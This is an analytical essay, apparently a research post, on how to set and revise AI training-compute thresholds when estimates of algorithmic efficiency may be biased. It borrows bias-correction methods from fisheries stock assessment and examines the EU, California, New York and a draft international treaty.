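The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a more direct comparison because its scores for old models change. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new models and new benchmark results can shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same. The scale is fixed at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New benchmarks regularly enter the calculation, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven of its latest additions fed into the index.

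In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. By November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter listed it at 169. The difference could come from a joint refit or from results on benchmarks that Astra had not been tested on by September. Epoch AI's general description of how scores change does not show which it was.

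Earlier and later scores for three other models also differ. The first score for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, a short news item.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8 (April 2026) | 141.1 (early September 2026) | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (spring 2026) | 161.7 (early September 2026) | About +3 |
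| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (early September 2026) | 162 (mid-September 2026) | About +1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 (September 2026) | 169 (November 2026) | +3 |

All four scores rose, but they are not independent evidence, because a single refit can stretch the scale and move many models' scores at once. The two scores for GPT-5 nano may also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. These four were chosen only because two dated scores were at hand for each, so other models' scores may have fallen.

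Changes of this size would matter for efficiency. The 20 points between the index's two fixed models correspond to 0.84 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, so three points are about 0.13 units. If a model's training compute is known, their equation credits the whole increase to better methods and data. At their average value of 0.168 for k, the effect of compute on capability, the model's estimated efficiency would roughly double:

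exp(0.126 / 0.168) ≈ 2.1

This conversion is rough because a refit that stretches the scale could also change k. The growth rate of efficiency would rise only if new models gained more than old ones. GPT-5 nano was already eight months old when it received its earlier score and still gained 2.3 points, so the increases may not be specific to new models. Testing this would require comparing complete copies of the index from different dates.

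Ho and colleagues expect a different kind of revision. They think their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, so those estimates should come down as models improve. The method predicts a model's score from the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, using an S-shaped curve where a gap of zero means a score of 50 percent. The curve is flat near zero, so when almost every model scores there, a hard benchmark and a much harder one produce nearly the same scores.

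The effect on the models' own scores is less clear, because a result near zero gives little information about capability. If overestimated difficulty made the newest models look too capable, later refits would lower their scores, but the four scores in the table went up.

### How to calculate a rho for efficiency

So far there is no good evidence that estimates of past efficiency drift in one direction. Revised figures for the same period have gone both ways. Capability scores and forecasts tend to start too low, but there are few scores, and the forecasts are about the future rather than past efficiency. A consistent drift remains possible, and a version of Mohn's rho could test for it.

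The ordinary formula averages relative differences, which works badly for numbers that can be wrong by a factor of ten. If a first estimate of 20× later becomes 2×, the relative difference is +9. If 2× becomes 20×, it is only −0.9. Logarithms treat the two errors as equal in size, at +2.3 and −2.3. Let E(y | y) be the gain in efficiency from a fixed reference date to year y, estimated from data through year y, and E(y | Y) the gain over the same years estimated from data through the latest year, Y. With n peels,

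log rho = (1/n) × Σ [ln E(y | y) − ln E(y | Y)]

where the sum runs over the peels' terminal years. A negative result means that first estimates were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a compute threshold. The table gives an invented example with 2022 as the reference date.

| Terminal year of peel | Gain estimated at the time | Gain estimated from all data | Difference in logarithms |
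|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3× | 4× | −0.29 |
| 2024 | 8× | 12× | −0.41 |
| 2025 | 30× | 40× | −0.29 |

The average is −0.33. Since e^−0.33 is 0.72, the first estimates were typically 28 percent below the later ones. The equivalent of a rho adjustment would divide the newest estimate by 0.72, raising it by 39 percent.

The analyst would have to hold the size of the training run constant. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 6,930× gain to known innovations at the compute of the largest 2023 runs, and a 21,400× gain at the compute they assumed for 2025. Nearly all of the difference comes from applying the same scale-dependent improvements to larger runs. An analyst who let the scale grow from one peel to the next would mistake the difference for an upward revision.

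Deciding what to delete is harder for AI models than for a fishery. A fish survey carried out in 2024 provides data for 2024, but researchers may test a 2024 model on a new benchmark in 2026, or learn only then how much compute it took. Deleting models by release date leaves this later information in the peel. To reproduce what people could have known in 2024, the analyst would also have to remove every test result and compute figure that became available afterward. The most recent models in each peel would then have few scores, much as the youngest fish have passed through few surveys. Ho and colleagues included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so some recent models would drop out.

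The published results hint at what a peel of that study might find. Of the three Llama families behind its value of k, Llama 3.1 came out last, in July 2024. A peel that ended before then would include only the first two families, whose average k is 0.19. Those families gave growth rates of 4× and 5× a year, compared with 6× when all three are averaged. Considering only the change in k, the newer data would have raised the estimate. But that increase depends on one family of four models, and removing all the later models could also change the estimated quality of the methods and data, in either direction.

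Ho and colleagues have published their code, so others could run the full calculation. There would be few yearly peels, because the first Llama family appeared only in February 2023. Quarterly peels would provide more comparisons, but the peels would share most of their data. To judge whether chance could explain the result, analysts could adapt the test that Breivik and colleagues designed for fish stocks, simulating new AI models and benchmark scores instead of catches and surveys.

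As with Mohn's rho, a result near zero would not prove the estimates right. Suppose the true k is 0.12, the value from the Llama 3.1 family, but every peel and the full model use 0.168. The peels and the full model would agree that efficiency grows about 6× a year, which would be too low because the Llama 3.1 figures imply about 20×.

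## Setting a compute threshold when the efficiency estimate may be biased

A regulator who wants a compute threshold to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency has to choose a growth rate, even though nobody yet knows whether efficiency estimates drift. Existing laws and treaty drafts give someone the power or duty to reconsider the threshold, but their provisions on updating include no method for estimating efficiency and no guidance on what to do if the estimates tend to be too low.

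### Who can change a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, text consolidated to 27 July 2026) requires the European Commission to amend this figure when developments such as algorithmic improvements make that necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, without a new law. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent.

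Much of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Euronews (2025) quoted a complaint from CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, that a package of amendments had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

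An outdated threshold may be too low or too high, depending on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover whichever models are at the frontier should rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability should fall as efficiency improves. The phrase "state of the art" could be read as supporting either purpose.

California's law is of the first kind. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the factors the department must weigh, which include simplicity, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and whether developers can tell before training begins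 that it will be. Algorithmic efficiency is not on the list. Only the Legislature can adopt a change. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. From 2028, a new state office must report every year and include any updates to the law that it recommends.

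Treaty proposals would go further by prohibiting large training runs. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Existing models could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

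The draft lets the thresholds fall but sets no schedule. A technical body proposes changes, and its director can make one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so if they disagree about an emergency cut, the older, looser threshold returns. A separate proposal by Miotti and Wasil, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have states meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

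### A wrong rate compounds, a late measurement does not

For a threshold meant to hold capability fixed, the size of the error follows from two numbers. Let efficiency grow by a factor of g a year, and let the regulator divide the threshold by an estimated factor e each year. After n years the threshold is 1/e^n of the original, but each operation is worth g^n as much, so

effective compute allowed = (g / e)^n × original

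If efficiency grows 6× a year and the regulator assumes 3×, the law allows twice the intended effective compute after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. If the regulator assumes 6× and efficiency actually grows 3×, the law allows an eighth of the intended amount after three years.

Now suppose that the regulator measures efficiency correctly but L years late, and sets each year's threshold from the latest measurement. The threshold then misses only the most recent L years of growth:

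effective compute allowed = g^L × original

With growth of 6× a year, a one-year lag makes the threshold six times too loose in the first year and in the fifth. A six-month lag makes it 2.4 times too loose. The lag does more harm than the wrong rate for the first two years, and less from the third year on. The error from the lag does not compound, because each new measurement replaces the last and the unmeasured period stays the same length. The error from a wrong rate compounds over all the time since the law took effect.

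A regulator can also combine the two by measuring efficiency every year and using the assumed rate only to cover the lag. The error is then (g / e)^L. The table compares three rules after five years, with an assumed rate of 3× and a lag of one year. Each figure is the effective compute allowed, as a multiple of the intended amount.

| True growth per year | Threshold never changed | Threshold divided by 3 every year | Efficiency remeasured every year, last year projected at 3× |
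|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 3× | 243 | 1 | 1 |
| 6× | 7,776 | 32 | 2 |
| 10× | 100,000 | 412 | 3.3 |

Remeasuring efficiency limits the error from assuming a growth rate that is too high or too low, but only if the measurements are sound. The error will compound again if every measurement misses the same share of each year's growth, as small experiments might when efficiency gains depend on scale.

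Slow decisions lengthen the lag. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the EU's threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier. In that time, efficiency would have grown 16-fold at 3× a year, or 316-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year. In California, the lag would also include the time between a recommendation and a vote in the Legislature.

### Five corrections to borrow from fisheries

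Each fisheries response can be turned into a proposal for AI regulators. The legal texts already contain parts of some of these proposals, but they don't include a procedure for handling a biased efficiency estimate.

A regulator could correct the threshold by the size of past revisions, as the rho adjustment does for biomass. In the invented example of a rho for efficiency, first estimates were typically 28 percent below later ones. If the newest estimate is that efficiency has improved 100-fold since the law passed, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 10^23, and the correction would lower it further to 7.2 × 10^22. The calculation is easy, but it requires a consistent series of past estimates, and until one exists the correction would mostly reflect noise. Developers have some of the missing data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)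 lists the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that the companies could feasibly help to resolve.

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's decision tree could become a short list of questions for each review:

1. Have later estimates for the same years been higher than the first ones, by more than chance would explain? If so, lower the threshold by the typical revision.
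2. If the evidence is mixed, did the first estimates tend to be too low? If not, make no correction.
3. Is there a separate reason to expect an underestimate, such as a new training method that has not yet reached the data? If not, leave the decision to the analysts.
4. Would the correction mainly bring in models that capability tests show to be harmless? If so, make no correction. Otherwise, lower the threshold.

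Like the original, this procedure corrects more readily in one direction, which can make the threshold too low. Suppose the estimates have no drift, but half of all reviews indicate a 28 percent cut by chance and the other half indicate an increase. A regulator who makes only the cuts will set the threshold 14 percent too low on average, a small bias compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. If each cut applied to the previous year's corrected threshold, the bias would grow, and after five annual reviews the threshold would average less than half its proper level. The regulator should therefore calculate the threshold afresh at each review.

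The emergency power in the draft treaty already favors lowering the threshold, since the director may use it only where inaction is a risk. For the whole procedure to do the same, a cut would have to stay in force until the council agreed to reverse it.

A standing margin is simpler to administer, but it would have to be far larger than New England's 25 percent. To cover one year of growth at 50×, the top of Epoch AI's range, a regulator would have to set the threshold at a fifth of the level implied by the central estimate of 10×. If growth turned out to be 2×, the bottom of the range, the threshold would be 25 times too low. In December 2025, Scher at MIRI forecast growth of about 20× over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. Covering the top of that interval would require a tenfold margin.

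Underestimating how fast algorithmic efficiency grows also uses up a fixed margin. If the true annual growth factor is twice the assumed one, a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. That is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. If the threshold stayed fixed, a permitted training run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year if efficiency grew 3× a year, or in less than six months if it grew 10× a year. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would raise efficiency.

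Before adopting any rule, regulators could test it in a closed-loop simulation. Simulated developers would become more efficient at a rate hidden from a simulated regulator, which would set a threshold each year using benchmark scores and compute figures, some late and some missing. Running each rule under several patterns of efficiency growth, including a sudden invention and gains that grow with scale, would show which rules fail badly. A model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which efficiency growth depends on human researchers, the capability of existing AI and compute for experiments, could be a starting point.

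Running the simulation would be easier than deciding what counts as failure. Goto and colleagues could use the saithe stock's lowest recorded biomass as the danger limit. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, so regulators would have to choose a limit by judgment.

The last proposal is to fall back on direct capability tests, which do not depend on an efficiency estimate, much as fisheries managers fall back on surveys when an assessment fails. The EU can already act on capability alone. The draft treaty provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which its technical body could use to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Regulators could name the tests and the conditions for switching to them in advance, as ICES did for the Faroese stocks.

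However, tests come late. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues use compute as a proxy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that once a dangerous model exists, governments may be unable to verify that its developer has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. To catch problems sooner, the draft treaty lets inspectors examine a model partway through training and pause the run.

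Rival states would also have to trust each other's tests. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that each side would need proof that the tested model is the one in use, without either having to reveal its secrets. They thought the science of such evaluations was at an early stage.

### Whether a cap slows the growth of efficiency

The arithmetic so far has treated efficiency growth as unaffected by the threshold. That is reasonable for laws like California's, which impose duties on developers but don't limit how much compute they use. A prohibition, however, could slow efficiency growth in two ways.

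A compute threshold would hold back efficiency gains that grow with scale, such as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain more of the measured progress in efficiency than new inventions do. That source of progress stops if training runs stop growing.

A regulator who ignores that efficiency gains can be smaller for smaller runs will lower the threshold too far. Suppose better methods have made training runs of 10^25 FLOP 100 times as efficient, but the gain halves with every tenfold reduction in compute. Dividing the threshold by 100 gives 10^23 FLOP. At that size the gain is only 25×, so the largest permitted run has an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the intended 10^25. The right threshold is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator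 can avoid this mistake by measuring efficiency in runs of the size the law will permit rather than at the frontier.

A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original research on each. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight processors. A quarter of the innovations required almost no training. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia's high-end AI chips from 2022.

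These limits are stricter than the draft treaty's ban because they apply to all the experiments behind an innovation together, while the ban applies to each training run separately. On this evidence, a cap on single runs would leave most kinds of discovery possible. The treaty would slow discovery mainly through its other rules, which restrict research directly and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

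The catalog leaves out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret and most of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, so the true compute needs may be higher. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap could then slow progress more. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might concentrate on methods that help small models. Both would raise efficiency in the range that a cap permits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points to DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that a developer with limited hardware can come close to the frontier.

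A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency growth without stopping it, but nobody can estimate well in advance by how much. This is another reason not to fix a schedule of cuts when the law passes. The schedule would be based on growth rates from a period when compute was rising freely, so it would tend to become too strict.

### Where the comparison with fisheries is weakest

AI has no equivalent of the research surveys that track fish stocks independently of the fleet, and developers hold most of the relevant data. A simple substitute would be to train a model to the same standard every year with the best known methods and record the compute used. Cunningham and colleagues use a measure of this kind and report that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Repeating this test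 would be cheap because GPT-2 is small, but it would miss secret methods and any gains that appear only in large runs, much as a survey trawl misses fish it cannot reach. The draft treaty would provide better data, since developers would have to hand over their code and training data for inspection before any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Past revisions may also be of little use in predicting future ones, as was true for many New England groundfish. AI has the additional problem that a single invention, such as the transformer, can bring years of progress at once.

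AI systems are also beginning to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be growing. If progress does speed up, a correction based on revisions from slower years would be too small. Frequent reviews and emergency powers limit how long a threshold stays wrong after such a change, though they can't be used to predict it.

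The harm from a threshold that is too strict depends on what the law requires. In New York, a developer just above the threshold must publish reports and disclose serious safety incidents, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the draft treaty, nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which took 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. In the EU, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported a rebuttal mechanism, which would presumably let a developer contest its model's classification. Exceptions reduce the harm from a strict threshold, but they require the judgments about capability that a compute limit was supposed to avoid.

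Fisheries managers can also close a fishery when every other measure fails, but regulators can lower a compute threshold only until the hardware it covers becomes too common to monitor. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If efficiency triples each year, keeping the same level of control means lowering the limit from 16 chips to one within two and a half years. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the limit would have to fall to one chip in about 14 months.

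Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore argues that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would also need to restrict some research, for example by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. These checks would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.
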